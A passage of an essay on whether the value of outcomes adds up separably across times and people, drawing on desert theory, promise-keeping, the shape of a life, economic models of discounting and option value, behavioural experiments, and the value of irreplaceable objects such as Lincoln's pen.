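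A utilitarian can reply that we think this because punishment deters people, and that the intuition lingers when we imagine cases where it can't. We can test this reply with a case from *Explaining the Geometry of Desert*, in which a criminal escapes punishment but is then crippled in a car accident and suffers as much as he deserves. The paper holds that this is intrinsically as good as the same suffering imposed by a reliable court. The accident deters nobody, so someone who sees nothing good in it has some reason to think they valued punishment for its effects. If they did, their support for punishment is compatible with separability.

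### Desert as a formula

Shelly Kagan's book *The Geometry of Desert* represents what a person deserves with a mountain-shaped graph. According to a review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, the horizontal axis shows how well off the person is, and the vertical axis shows how good that is from the point of view of desert. The peak marks the level of well-being the person deserves. They have less than they deserve to the left of the peak and more to the right. The more virtuous the person is, the further right the peak is.

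We can turn a simple mountain with straight, equal slopes into a formula and add the person's well-being:

V = w − k|w − d|

Here w is the well-being someone gets, d is what they deserve, and k is how much a mismatch matters. Suppose that the innocent deserve 10 and wrongdoers deserve −10, and that flourishing is worth 10 and suffering −10. (The deed is bad too, but it is equally bad whatever happens later.)

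| | Deserves | Gets | Value if k = 2 | Value if k = ½ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Innocent, flourishes | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Innocent, suffers | 10 | −10 | −50 | −20 |
| Wrongdoer, suffers | −10 | −10 | −10 | −10 |
| Wrongdoer, flourishes | −10 | 10 | −30 | 0 |

If k is 2, the world is better if the wrongdoer suffers than if they flourish. If k is ½, it's worse, but the wrongdoer's suffering lowers the world's value by only 10, while the innocent person's lowers it by 30. Ross's verdict also follows from the formula for both values of k. When the innocent person flourishes and the wrongdoer suffers, their values add up to 0. When it's the other way round, they add up to −80 if k is 2 and −20 if k is ½. So if desert matters at all, the value of what happens to people now depends on what they did before.

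Fred Feldman developed a formula of this kind in *Adjusting utility for justice* (1995) to answer the complaint that utilitarians ignore justice. He imagines a world of Haves, who have always enjoyed plenty of pleasure, and Have Nots. Utilitarians must give the next benefit to whoever gets the most out of it, even if that is one of the Haves. Feldman therefore adjusts the value of each pleasure and pain for how much the recipient deserves it. Arrhenius explains in *Desert as Fit* that what people deserve depends, on this view, on their moral worth, efforts and rightful claims, but also on whether they have had more or less than their share of pleasure so far. The Have Nots can therefore deserve the next benefit even though nobody has done anything wrong. In *Desert*, Feldman adds that people can deserve things because of what is going to happen to them, so the value of a pleasure may depend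 on the future as well as the past.

Feldman assigns a value of 2 to a life in which someone deserves one unit of pleasure and gets it, and −49 to a life in which someone deserves a hundred units and gets one. Arrhenius splits each value into the value of the pleasure, which is 1 in both lives, and the value of the fit between what the person gets and what they deserve, which is 1 in the first life and −50 in the second.

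Ingmar Persson argues in *Ambiguities in Feldman's Desert-adjusted Values* that Feldman mixes up two ideas. On the fit idea, value depends on how close people come to getting what they deserve. On the merit idea, a pleasure is worth more the more deserving its recipient is. The −49 comes from the fit idea. On the merit idea, the single unit of pleasure should be worth more in the second life than in the first, and Arrhenius shows that Feldman's stated principles imply this. Desert theorists therefore disagree even about a case with one person and one pleasure, but both ideas make the pleasure's value depend on facts outside the moment when it occurs.

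Some judgments about desert don't fit Kagan's mountain-shaped graph, whose peak marks what a person deserves. Kagan's reviewer mentions Germans who took part in Nazi crimes and received very lenient sentences after the war. On the graph, even a short sentence is an improvement, because it brings a guilty person closer to the peak. The reviewer isn't sure it is one, because a token punishment can mark the matter as settled and be worse than no punishment.

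### What other people deserve

Feldman's theory, as Arrhenius states it, adds up the values of whole lives. It is separable across people but not across the years of a life. Hurka (2014), in *Desert*, thinks that this leaves out how people's shares compare. Suppose A and B are equally virtuous and both have less pleasure than they deserve, but B has much more than A. Reducing B's pleasure to A's level moves B even further from what B deserves. Yet Hurka thinks many of us will see an improvement in one respect, because the two now get equal shares for equal virtue.

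Hurka therefore adds a value for the pattern, which is 5 when people's shares are in proportion to their virtue and −10 when they are the exact opposite. For cases in between, Hurka plots A's pleasure against B's and measures the angle between the actual and proportional shares. Suppose the value falls evenly with the angle. If A has 4 units of pleasure, raising B from 4 to 8 lowers the value of the pattern from 5 to about 3.5. If A has 8 units, the same change raises it from about 3.5 to 5. If B's getting closer to what B deserves is worth 4 by itself, the whole change is worth about 2.5 in the first case and about 5.5 in the second, so the value of B's gain depends on how much A has.

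How far this dependence reaches is a serious problem for the view. In Hurka's most persuasive example, there is no exactly right sentence for a crime, so two judges who make no mistakes might give one year and two years for the same offence. Hurka thinks this difference is unjust even if neither sentence is. He connects this to the idea that a legal system should treat its citizens even-handedly, which gives no reason to compare sentences on planets that share no courts. But the general principle about virtue and pleasure doesn't have this limit. If it covers everyone who ever lives, then to know how good it would be to make a kind person happy today, we would have to find out how the ancient Egyptians' happiness compared with their virtue.

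### Adding up larger units

A defender of additivity can accept these judgments about desert and still hold that value adds up, as long as we choose the right things to add. Zimmerman illustrates this with malicious pleasure. Suppose John's being pleased at Mary's pain is worth −10. If John's being pleased were worth +5 by itself, we would have an organic unity. But Zimmerman thinks that only a state described in enough detail has a value. The bare fact that John is pleased leaves out what he is pleased about, so on his view it has no value, not even zero.

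This raises a problem of double counting. John's being pleased at Mary's pain while sitting down is also worth −10, but it isn't a second evil. Zimmerman's solution counts only valuable states that have no valuable states among their parts. Several other philosophers, including Gilbert Harman in 1967 and Feldman, have used a similar notion of basic value, and Graham Oddie defends additivity in a related way under the name axiological atomism. In *Basic Final Value and Zimmerman's The Nature of Intrinsic Value*, Perrine derives a contradiction from Zimmerman's version, given a plausible assumption about value. Perrine also sketches a replacement, so the general strategy doesn't depend on Zimmerman's details.

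If we apply the method to desert, the smallest valuable state would be something like "betrayed a friend at 25 and lives in comfort at 80". We can give it a bad score, give "betrayed nobody at 25 and lives in comfort at 80" a good one, and add up the scores of all such states. But each state covers 55 years, so no single decade contains one, and a sum over these states isn't a sum over decades. Zimmerman says that the method can accommodate any theory of value, including one on which nothing smaller than the entire world has value. The method uses larger units where redescription used longer descriptions, but it has the same problem, because value can add up in this sense whether or not it is separable across space and time.

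Neither Moore's kind of holism nor Dancy's lets us avoid this problem by giving the value of desert a date. Moore would keep the pain at −5 and add 11 for its combination with the wickedness. That 11 has no date because it belongs to the deed and the pain together. Dancy (2003), in *Are there organic unities?*, lets the value of the pain itself depend on its context, so it might be worth +6 when it follows wickedness. The deed and the pain total −4 on both views. Dancy's +6 has a date, but two exactly similar pains can then differ in value because one person is guilty and the other isn't, which fails the duplicate test.

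The larger units do preserve additivity across people, at least for what individuals deserve. Each life contains both the deeds and the rewards, so we can value each life as a whole and then add the values. Dividing history into regions is harder because lives, like promises, cross the boundaries between periods. A region that cuts through no lives must include nearly all of a planet's history. If people do wrong on one planet and grow old on another, both planets must be in the same region.

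### Does a broken promise make the outcome worse?

Ross listed keeping promises among our basic duties, and used an example to show that this duty doesn't reduce to doing good. In his example, keeping a promise to Edward would produce 100 units of good, while breaking it would produce 101 units for James. Ross thought you should keep the promise unless breaking it would do much more good than keeping it.

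One explanation of Ross's verdict is that helping James has the better outcome, by one unit, but is wrong. The other is that a broken promise is bad in itself. If its badness counts for 5 units, breaking your promise produces a total of 96, which is less than the 100 from keeping it. As with the promise about the orchard, only the second explanation is a problem for separability, because on that explanation your promise changes which outcome is better.

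To find out which explanation you accept, suppose you could stop two strangers from breaking equally serious promises by breaking your own. If each broken promise makes the world worse by 5, you should break yours, since there will be one broken promise instead of two. If you think you should keep it anyway, you are treating the promise as a duty that binds you in particular. Philosophers call the general puzzle the paradox of deontology, and their usual example is killing one person to prevent two killings. People who don't think the paradox undermines such duties can hold strict views about promises and still believe that the value of outcomes is separable.

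Some of Ross's opponents thought the badness of a broken promise was part of the outcome. They were ideal utilitarians, who hold that the right act is the one that produces the most good and that pleasure is only one of the goods. Ross challenged them with the case of a dying man who entrusts his property to a friend after the friend promises to give it to a third person. The third person doesn't know about the promise, and somebody else could make better use of the property. Ross thought it would be outrageous to break the promise, even though doing so would disappoint nobody. Ideal utilitarians can agree if they count promise-keeping as a good. They can also argue that Ross has no grounds to object, because he already counted justice as a good, and justice, like promise-keeping, is a relation between things.

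Ross sometimes leaned towards treating justice as a duty instead. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that Ross would lose little by this change, and it would remove one source of history-dependence from Ross's account of value. But Ross would then have trouble explaining why one of the two worlds is better. Nobody in that example has to choose between the worlds or has promised anything, so a duty can't explain the difference. In this respect, desert is a stronger objection to separability than promises are.

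The ideal utilitarian W. A. Pickard-Cambridge gave examples in which the past promise doesn't seem to matter by itself. In one, Chuck promises to replace a string on Peter's violin by tomorrow afternoon, but Peter then falls ill and can never play again. Chuck no longer seems obliged to replace the string, and it's hard to see anything bad about not doing so. Ross replied that Chuck and Peter both understood the promise to lapse in such a case. Pickard-Cambridge's side can answer that they understood it that way because replacing the string would do no good. Ross also allowed that recent and explicit promises bind us more, partly because the other person has a stronger expectation that we will keep them. Expectations exist in the present, so a sum over times can count the disappointment at the time it occurs.

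### Experiments on luck, merit and promises

The economists Ingvild Almås, Alexander Cappelen and Bertil Tungodden tested how much the source of people's earnings matters in *Cutthroat Capitalism versus Cuddly Socialism* (2020). They hired workers online, put them in pairs, and asked roughly a thousand Americans and a thousand Norwegians to divide real money between the two workers in a pair. One worker was due to receive $6 and the other nothing, unless the person deciding changed this. In some pairs the $6 was due to the winner of a lottery, and in others to the more productive worker. The workers did not learn which of them was due to receive it.

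Participants in both countries accepted much more inequality when it came from productivity. By comparing the groups, the researchers estimated that about four in ten people in each country would split lottery winnings equally but let the more productive worker keep more. Norwegians were much more likely than Americans to divide the money equally in both situations. *Fairness Across the World*, by the same team and Erik Sørensen, extended the study to more than 65,000 people in 60 countries. The source of the inequality again mattered a lot, more than whether redistribution wasted money, but views on whether rewarding merit is fair varied widely between countries.

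Those four in ten look like people whose values depend on history. Both situations involve two workers and $6, but for them, which division is better depends on how one worker came to be ahead. The workers didn't know who was ahead, so participants were probably not trying to avoid resentment. But they may have been doing what they thought they owed to someone who had earned the money, which would make this evidence about duty rather than the value of outcomes. The work and the payment were also close together in time, so even a region as short as a month could contain both.

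Gary Charness and Martin Dufwenberg's *Promises and Partnership* (2006) reports the best-known experiment on promises. Player A can end the game at once, which gives both players $5. If A continues, player B can either keep $14 and leave A with nothing, or cooperate, which gives B $10 and A a five-in-six chance of $12. Without messages, 44 per cent of the B players chose to cooperate. When B could first send A a message, 67 per cent did, and many of the messages were promises. Charness and Dufwenberg attributed the increase to guilt, because a promise raises A's expectations and B would feel worse about disappointing them.

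If that's the whole explanation, the past promise matters only through what A expects now. Christoph Vanberg separated the promise from the expectation in *Why Do People Keep Their Promises?* (2008). Pairs exchanged messages before a similar game, and Vanberg then gave half of the deciding players a new partner. These players knew about the switch and could read what someone else had promised the new partner. The new partner didn't know about the switch, and so had the same expectations as before. Among players who had made a promise and still had the same partner, 73 per cent cooperated. Among those whose new partner had received a promise from someone else, 54 per cent did. Expectations alone can't explain the gap, so people seem to care about keeping their own word.

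Expectations matter too. In *Promises and Expectations*, Florian Ederer and Alexander Stremitzer (2017) varied how much the other person could reasonably expect and found that people were more likely to keep a promise when that expectation was higher.

Vanberg's result also suggests that people don't think a broken promise makes the outcome itself worse. If they did, players should have cared whether a new partner got what someone else had promised them. But they treated new partners who had received a promise much like those who hadn't. They acted as if a promise bound only the person who made it, which is what we'd expect if a promise creates a duty without changing the value of the outcome.

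## Does the order of events change how good they are?

If people deserve things for what they did long ago, the value of what happens now depends on the past. The past might also matter when nobody has done wrong or made a promise. Many people think a life that gets better is worth more than one that gets worse, even if both contain the same good and bad moments. Philosophers discuss this idea as the "shape of a life", and economists and psychologists have studied similar preferences about the order of dinners, payments and pains.

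### Two lives in opposite order

David Velleman's *Well-Being and Time* (1991) describes two possible lives. One begins with a deprived childhood, a troubled youth and early setbacks, followed by success in middle age and a peaceful retirement. The other begins with a blissful childhood and early triumphs, followed by disasters in midlife and misery in old age. Suppose every moment in one life matches an equally good moment in the other. Velleman thinks most people would still call the improving life better, and concludes that the value of a life isn't the sum of the well-being in its moments.

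Preferring an improving life to a declining one is compatible with separability. Suppose the three stages of the improving life score 2, 5 and 8, and those of the declining life score 8, 5 and 2. Both lives total 15. If we do the opposite of time discounting and count the middle stage twice and the last stage three times, the improving life gets 36 and the declining life 24. This weighted total is still a sum in which each stage contributes the same amount whatever the other stages are like.

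In *Goods and Lives*, Michael Slote compares a politician who wins high office after years without power with one who holds the same office when young, then loses it permanently. Both do much good in office. Slote thinks the politician who succeeds late has the more fortunate life, because we give more weight to what happens late in life.

Velleman doubts that the date of a success matters in itself. He suspects that a politician offered ten years of success, in either their thirties or their fifties, would be indifferent between the two if told nothing about the rest of their life. They would start to care if they were told that the late success would follow a slow rise and the early success would come before a fall.

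Another proposal is that gains in well-being are good in themselves and losses are bad. If gains and losses count equally, the value of a life is still a sum over stages, because the changes add up to the last score minus the first. For example, the changes from 2 to 5 and from 5 to 8 add up to 6, which is 8 minus 2. The proposal breaks separability only if losses count for more than gains of the same size. Suppose each point gained adds 1 to the value of a life, on top of the scores themselves, and each point lost subtracts 3. Then (5, 8, 10) is better than (5, 5, 10), by 28 to 25, but (5, 8, 5) is worse than (5, 5, 5), by 12 to 15. So a happy middle age improves a life that goes on getting better but makes a life worse if well-being then falls back to where it was. This reversal violates separability, but it's hard to believe that someone would have been better off without their happy years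 because the happiness ended.

### Efforts rewarded and efforts wasted

An upward slope might also matter only because it tends to accompany something else that is good. Dorsey (2015), in *The Significance of a Life's Shape*, focuses on this question, asking what would best explain the importance of shape before asking what we can learn from it about well-being.

Velleman's explanation is that events get part of their meaning from their place in a life story. A politician's years of toil might end in an election victory, or in a winning lottery ticket and early retirement. Even if both leave the politician equally well off from then on, the victory rewards the toil, while the lottery win makes it pointless. Similarly, ten unhappy years of marriage might lead to a happy marriage with the same person, or to divorce and an equally happy second marriage. The bad years helped build the later happiness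 in the first case but were wasted in the second.

These cases threaten separability, which we can see by varying both the effort and the reward. Suppose someone struggles for twenty years as either a painter or a politician, and then has a lucky late success in one of those fields. The four possible combinations of struggle and success give four lives with equally good moments.

| | Succeeds as a painter | Succeeds as a politician |
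|---|---|---|
| Struggled as a painter | Effort rewarded | Effort wasted |
| Struggled as a politician | Effort wasted | Effort rewarded |

If rewarded effort is better than wasted effort, then which success is better depends on what the person did before. Weighting early and late years differently can't capture this, because the timing is the same in every case.

A life's value could still be the sum of the values of its moments if the extra value went to the years of struggle, which later success made worthwhile. Velleman objects that when someone's hopes come true after a hard youth, we say the later years made up for it, not that it wasn't so bad after all. He therefore thinks that people have two kinds of interest, in being well off at particular moments and in having a good life, and that the value of a life can't be calculated from the value of its moments. Like Moore's extra value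 for deserved punishment, the value of a rewarded effort doesn't belong to any particular time.

Another of Velleman's arguments is less convincing. If well-being simply added up, each happy year of childhood would raise the minimum value the whole life could have. Velleman thinks this is absurd, because nobody reads the opening chapters of a biography and concludes that its subject is already "fifteen years to the good". But it doesn't seem absurd to say that someone had a happy childhood and that nothing later can take it away from them. Saying so still allows that a long, miserable adulthood could outweigh those years many times over.

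Connie Rosati's *Narrative and Personal Good* (2010) breaks views like Velleman's into separate claims. The first is that relations between the parts of a life affect how good the life is for the person, and another is that these relations are narrative. Rosati doubts the combined view but thinks the stories we tell about ourselves may still make some difference to our good. If they do so by comforting or encouraging us, we benefit when we tell or remember the story, so a sum over moments can include that benefit.

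### Do the later moments contain more good?

Feldman, whose formula for desert allows for history, defends a hedonist answer to the problem of shape in *Pleasure and the Good Life* (2004). He argues that people usually take pleasure in seeing their lives improve and are pained when their lives decline. So the improving life contains more pleasure, and a hedonist can agree that it's better. Richard Kraut, in a chapter also called *Well-Being and Time*, similarly holds that we should judge a life by adding up its goods and subtracting its bads, and that narrative matters only when it affects our experience.

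Velleman can reply that the example rules this out, because the moments are equally good by stipulation. The blissful childhood must therefore include enough extra joy to match any pride in the peaceful retirement. But we may not follow the stipulation when we picture the two lives. It's easy to imagine an old person looking back with satisfaction or regret, and much harder to imagine a child with exactly the right amount of extra joy.

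The stipulation is easier to follow if nobody can look back. Suppose an illness at 40 erases all memory of earlier life, and nobody else remembers it either. If an upward slope now seems to matter much less, pride and regret probably explain most of why it seemed to matter before. Forgetting makes less difference in the painter's case, because many people would still think it a shame if the painter's forgotten struggle came to nothing, although a hedonist will disagree.

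The preference for lives that improve over time could also be a bias. People may judge a whole life by imagining how they would feel in its last years, when a good ending is vivid and a bad childhood is far away.

*A new well-being atomism* (Hersch and Weltman, 2022) holds that the value of a life depends only on the value of each of its moments, and offers an account of momentary well-being meant to answer critics such as Velleman. How far this helps separability depends on what can count towards a moment's value. If a moment can be better because it fulfils an old ambition, two intrinsically identical moments can differ in value, which fails the duplicate test.

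### Discounting, habits and recursive preferences

Economists usually represent preferences over time with a discounted sum:

V = Σ δᵗ u(cₜ)

Here cₜ is what someone consumes in period t, u(cₜ) is how much that is worth to them at the time, and δ is a number between 0 and 1 that gives later periods less weight. *Preferences for Sequences of Outcomes* (Loewenstein and Prelec, 1993) points out the odd consequence that, given a fixed set of events, such a person would always schedule the best first and the worst last. They would want their health to deteriorate over their life, if the total were the same.

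In models of habit formation, people judge consumption against what they are used to. A simple version replaces u(cₜ), the utility of consumption in year t, with u(cₜ − ½cₜ₋₁). Suppose u is the square root, there is no discounting, and someone can spend either 6 this year and 6 next year, or 4 this year and 8 next year. If they spent nothing last year, the rising plan is better, by 4.45 to 4.18. If they spent 8 last year, the level plan is better, by 3.15 to 2.45, because a drop to 4 would leave them with nothing above their habit. The ranking depends on the past because past spending changes how the person experiences the present. If we describe each year by how satisfied the person is, the total is again a plain sum over years, so habits are no evidence that final value is holistic.

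Recursive preferences, which the economists Larry Epstein and Stanley Zin developed in 1989, work differently. They define the value of the present and everything after it in terms of the value of the future:

Vₜ = u(cₜ) + β φ⁻¹(E[φ(Vₜ₊₁)])

β discounts the future, E averages over what might happen, and φ expresses attitudes to risk. The last part of the formula gives the value of a future without risk that would be as good as the uncertain one. Meissner and Pfeiffer (2017) explain that in the standard discounted model, someone's aversion to risk fixes how willing they are to shift consumption between periods. Recursive preferences let the two vary independently, and economists have used them to study asset prices and the risks of climate change.

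Suppose a coin toss decides how much someone gets in each of the next two periods. In one arrangement, they get 10 both times or 5 both times, so the total is 20 or 10. In the other, they get 10 in one period and 5 in the other, and the toss decides only the order, so the total is always 15. A plain expected sum values both arrangements at 15. Under recursive preferences, if φ is the square root and the person learns the result at once, the arrangement with matching amounts is worth only about 14.6. Stanca (2023), in *Recursive Preferences, Correlation Aversion, and the Temporal Resolution of Uncertainty*, traces this to a dislike of risks that persist through time, and connects it to a fear that one's model of the world is wrong.

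Yet the formula doesn't include the past, so someone with these preferences ranks possible futures the same way whatever has already happened. Without uncertainty, φ and its inverse cancel, leaving the ordinary discounted sum. Epstein–Zin preferences are therefore additive for histories that are certain to happen, and fail only the stronger form of additivity that also covers gambles.

Other recursive rules aren't additive even without uncertainty. Hirofumi Uzawa proposed a model in which people who consume more today care less about the future. Suppose a lavish year is worth 5 and makes the future count for half, while a frugal year is worth 1 and makes the future count for nine tenths. If the future is worth 5, the lavish year is better, with a total of 7.5 against 5.5. If the future is worth 20, the frugal year is better, with 19 against 15. Which option is better today therefore depends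 on what comes later, but a better future is an improvement whatever happens today. Gorman's theorem doesn't make this rule additive, because it requires separable sets that partly overlap. The separable sets here are stretches of time that run to the end, and of any two such stretches, one contains the other.

### Dinners and weekends

Loewenstein and Prelec tested whether people's preferences fit a weighted sum over periods. They asked 95 Harvard students to choose between dinner at a fancy French restaurant and dinner at a local Greek one, and 86 per cent preferred the French. Of these, 80 per cent would rather have the French dinner in one month than in two. But when the same students chose the order of a French dinner and a Greek dinner, 57 per cent put the French one second. So at least 37 per cent made both choices, which means they gave the earlier date more weight than the later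 one when scheduling the French dinner alone, and less when ordering the two dinners.

This result is better evidence of narrow bracketing than of holistic values, because the same pattern appeared when the researchers replaced the Greek dinner with dinner at home. Most people eat at home most nights anyway, so mentioning it changed almost nothing about the options. The students answered nearly the same question in two ways, depending on whether the wording made them think of a sequence.

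In another example, 48 museum visitors in Chicago chose the order of two weekends, one with an irritating aunt who is a horrendous cook and one with friends. Ninety per cent put the aunt first when the weekends were consecutive, but only 52 per cent did when the second weekend was six months away. Loewenstein and Prelec compare the two visits to magnets, which affect each other strongly only when they are close together. People may want to see the aunt first so that they can enjoy their friends without dreading her, but be less willing to do so if it means waiting six months to see their friends.

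In the clearest test of separability, people chose when, over five Saturdays, to have a French dinner. Both options in each pair had the same plan for the last Saturday.

| Last Saturday | French dinner on first Saturday | French dinner on third Saturday |
|---|---|---|
| Eat at home | 12% | 88% |
| Fancy lobster dinner | 51% | 49% |

The lobster dinner is in both options in its row, so it shouldn't affect the choice if the value of the five Saturdays is the sum of each Saturday's value. But at least 39 per cent of the 51 people who answered changed their preference because of it. They seem to have wanted to spread the treats out.

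Loewenstein and Prelec put this desire into a formula. At each point in a sequence, let d be how far the enjoyment so far falls short of what an even spread would have given. Then

value = total enjoyment + β Σd + σ Σ|d|

where β is positive for people who like improvement and σ is negative for people who like an even spread. (This β has nothing to do with the discount factor above.) If σ is zero, the formula is a weighted sum over periods, which confirms that liking improvement doesn't by itself violate separability. The dislike of uneven sequences does. With β at 0.1 and σ at −0.2, a treat worth 1 is better on the second of three weekends than on the first if nothing follows, by 0.87 to 0.70. If a treat worth 2 follows on the third weekend, the first weekend is better, by 2.9 to 2.8.

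In a study of 52 visitors who rated thirty sequences of weekends, 77 per cent liked improvement and 67 per cent liked spreading. But at the average estimates, 0.28 for β and −0.13 for σ, the example in the last paragraph doesn't reverse. A second study, with 57 visitors, tested separability directly by changing one weekend and checking whether the ranking of the other four changed. The ranking changed in the direction the theory predicted in 29 of 36 comparisons, and statistical tests rejected separability for four of the five weekends.

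So people's preferences about weekend plans aren't separable. But people in the dinner examples had instructions to ignore scheduling problems but none to ignore anticipation. Three weeks without a treat might be dull, and a treat in the middle might relieve that. If so, how much people enjoy each weekend already depends on the weekends around it. People's sense of a good spread also seems to depend on the question they're asked. When Loewenstein and Prelec asked people to schedule two free dinners, those who had to use them within two years chose a median delay for the second dinner more than three times as long as those who had no deadline, even though a deadline gives nobody a reason to wait longer.

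### Endings

The psychologist Daniel Kahneman and colleagues published the best-known experiment on endings in 1993. Thirty-two students held a hand in painfully cold water at 14°C for 60 seconds. In another trial they did the same, then kept the hand in for another 30 seconds while the water warmed to 15°C, which was still unpleasant. When they had to choose one trial to repeat, 69 per cent chose the longer one, even though it contained all the pain of the shorter one and more.

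Kahneman's explanation is that people remember an episode by its worst moment and its end, and give little weight to how long it lasted. The students were choosing from memory, so they may have misjudged which trial hurt more. We would learn more about their values if they still chose the extra half-minute with a second-by-second record of their pain in front of them.

Diener, Wirtz and Oishi (2001), in *End Effects of Rated Life Quality*, found similar judgments about whole lives. People rated a wonderful life that ended suddenly above one that continued for some mildly pleasant years. They also rated a terrible life as more desirable if it had extra years that were only moderately bad. Velleman might welcome the first result, since he argued that someone can reasonably be willing to die with a few good weeks still ahead if that makes a better end to their story.

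But averaging could explain most of this without a story. If people judge a life by its average quality, mildly pleasant years lower the average of a wonderful life and moderately bad years raise the average of a terrible one. Average utilitarianism judges populations in the same way, which may be a mistake. Averaging can't be the whole explanation, because the extra years had a stronger effect at the end of a life than in the middle. Still, anyone who takes the ratings as a guide to value must accept that some people would be better off with additional years of suffering.

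### Health and repeated gambles

Health economists often assume that value adds up over time. To calculate quality-adjusted life years, they score each state of health, multiply the score by the time spent in that state, and add the results. In 1996, Jeff Richardson, Jane Hall and Glenn Salkeld tested this assumption by asking people to value whole sequences of health states in breast cancer scenarios, and the answers didn't match the sums for the separate states. The mismatch is a good reason to distrust the calculation but a weaker reason to reject separability, because the scores can miss part of what a person experiences in each state. A year of mild illness is worse for someone who knows that it will end in death, and a score for mild illness alone doesn't include the fear they feel during that year.

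Experiments with gambles test additivity in the stronger sense. *Multiattribute Utility Theory, Intertemporal Utility, and Correlation Aversion* (Andersen, Harrison and colleagues, 2018) reports an experiment in which 413 Danish adults chose between lotteries that paid on two dates. Some lotteries paid a large amount on one date and a small amount on the other. Others paid either large amounts on both dates or small amounts on both. People tended to avoid the lotteries whose payments matched, a preference called correlation aversion. The paper estimates that people facing an even chance of 3,850 kroner on both dates or 100 kroner on both would accept 1,522 kroner less than the average payment on each date to avoid the risk, and that 612 kroner of this was due to correlation aversion.

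Rohde and Yu (2022), in *Intertemporal Correlation Aversion*, measured the same preference among 256 students in Rotterdam without assuming a particular formula. The students valued lotteries that paid €5 or €10 on each of two dates. On average, they valued opposite payments more than matching ones, and the difference was 6 to 8 per cent of the value they put on two independent draws. But more than a third were indifferent to correlation, and between 12 and 17 per cent liked it. Only 5 per cent consistently preferred opposite payments to independent ones and independent ones to matching ones. The students' attitudes to correlation did not depend on whether they learned the outcome at once or had to wait.

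Both experiments paid people in money, which makes them weak evidence about how people value moments of life. Someone who puts both of Rohde and Yu's payments into the same bank account is choosing between a sure €15 and a gamble that pays €10 or €20. They can prefer the sure amount because they dislike risk to their total wealth, even if the value of what they experience on one date doesn't depend on what they experience on the other.

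Of these experiments, the five Saturdays experiment comes closest to testing the claim we started with, but even there, anticipation could change the moments people were comparing. Velleman's examples hold the moments fixed, but they rely on our ability to imagine them as fixed.

### Could a whole life be the unit?

As with desert, a defender of additivity can judge each life as a whole, including its shape, and then add up the lives. This approach is compatible with welfarism, the view that nothing is good unless it is good for somebody. Bramble (2014) points out in *Whole-Life Welfarism* that "good for somebody" can mean either that it makes them better off at a particular time or that it makes their life as a whole go better. On the whole-life reading, we can agree with Velleman about shape and still add up value across people.

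Effort and reward can fall in different lives. Suppose someone campaigns against an unjust law for thirty years and dies a month before parliament repeals it. If it's better for efforts to succeed than to be wasted, it's hard to see why dying a month too early should make a difference. But if the repeal makes the campaigner's life better, the value of that life depends on what happens after it ends. Many people seem to judge lives this way. Rozin and Stellar (2009), in *Posthumous events affect rated quality and happiness of lives*, found that events after a person's death changed how good and how happy others judged the life to have been. The happiness result suggests that some of the effect is a mistake, since events after people die can't change how they felt.

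Even if shape matters within a life, it may not matter across generations. Two civilisations could contain exactly the same lives, but one starts with poor and miserable generations and ends with flourishing ones, while the other has the reverse order. Nobody lives long enough to notice the trend. Velleman's argument gives no reason to prefer the civilisation that improves, because it rests on each person's interest in having a good life, and a civilisation isn't a person with interests of its own. Someone could still prefer it because the early generations worked for their descendants and those descendants benefited. They would then value the same relation between effort and reward, which can connect people who live centuries apart.

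## Do uniqueness and irreversible loss count against separability?

A fire can also undo efforts by destroying what they produced, and many people think this is especially bad when nothing can replace what is gone. They might mean that irreversible losses are bad because we can't correct them if we later find out we were wrong, which is compatible with adding up value across times. Or they might mean that losing something irreplaceable is bad in itself, even if we put something just as good in its place, and only this claim threatens separability.

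### Keeping an option open

The standard account of why irreversible choices call for extra caution comes from economics, particularly Arrow and Fisher's *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974). Suppose a government can develop a wild valley now, or leave it alone for a generation and then decide again. Development is permanent and is worth 10 per generation. The wild valley is worth 8 this generation. Next generation, it will be worth 16 if one of its plants turns out to cure a disease and 2 if not, with equal probability.

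| Plan | This generation | Next generation | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Develop now | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| Preserve, then develop | 8 | 10 | 18 |
| Preserve in both | 8 | 9 on average | 17 |
| Preserve, find out about the plant, then decide | 8 | 13 on average | 21 |

The government should develop now unless somebody will know more about the plant in a generation's time, in which case it should wait. The chance to learn raises the value of preserving the valley now from 18 to 21. Economists call this extra 3 "quasi-option value", which the OECD defines as the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible commitment. Waiting is better only because development is irreversible. If the government could turn a developed valley back into a wild one for free, it would do best to develop now and reconsider later, for a total of 23.

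The information is worth only 1 to the government overall, because without it the government would get 20 by developing immediately. *Information and the concept of option value* distinguishes these two quantities and adds that some standard conclusions need changing when it is possible to develop just part of the land.

Every total in the table is a plain sum over generations. The argument doesn't require the government to dislike risk, since it only compares averages. *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics* (Fisher 1997) discusses how the idea relates to similar work on business investment by Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck. A firm may have good reason to delay building a factory it could never resell, even if the empty plot is replaceable.

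When people object to losing a species or a language, they may only worry that we'll need it one day. To find out whether they also think the loss is bad in itself, we have to imagine that there is nothing more to learn and that a replacement would do everything the original did.

### Lincoln's pen

Moore held that a thing's intrinsic value depends only on what the thing is like in itself, so exact copies must have the same intrinsic value. Kagan (1998), in *Rethinking intrinsic value*, argues that we should leave open the possibility that intrinsic value also depends on a thing's relations to other things, including what it was once useful for. One of Kagan's examples is the pen Abraham Lincoln used to sign the Emancipation Proclamation. We might think the world is richer for having the pen, even though it has already served its purpose.

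If Kagan is right about the pen, value isn't separable across times. Suppose two museums each have an old pen. The pens are exactly alike, but Lincoln signed with one of them, and no record or physical trace shows which. A fire is about to destroy one pen, and the table gives the value of the one that survives.

| | Left pen survives | Right pen survives |
|---|---|---|
| Lincoln signed with the left pen | 5 | 1 |
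| Lincoln signed with the right pen | 1 | 5 |

As with desert, separate scores for the past and the present can't reproduce this table. Which pen it is better to save depends on what happened in 1863, even though the present is the same either way.

It makes no difference to separability whether the value belongs to Lincoln's pen or to the fact that the pen still exists, because that fact is about both 1863 and today and so doesn't belong to either period alone. Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen (2005), in *A Distinction in Value*, think the value belongs to the pen, because the fact is valuable only on account of it.

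### Restored dunes and replaced woods

Robert Elliot's *Faking Nature* (1982) makes a similar argument about landscapes. A mining company wants to dig up some sand dunes and promises to put them back exactly as they were. Elliot rejects the "restoration thesis", the claim that recreating the dunes would make up for destroying them, because we value wild places partly for their origin, which no engineer can recreate. Similarly, someone looking forward to owning a Vermeer will be disappointed with a perfect replica. Origins can also reduce a thing's value. Elliot imagines treasuring a delicate carving, then discovering that it is made from the bone of a person killed for the purpose.

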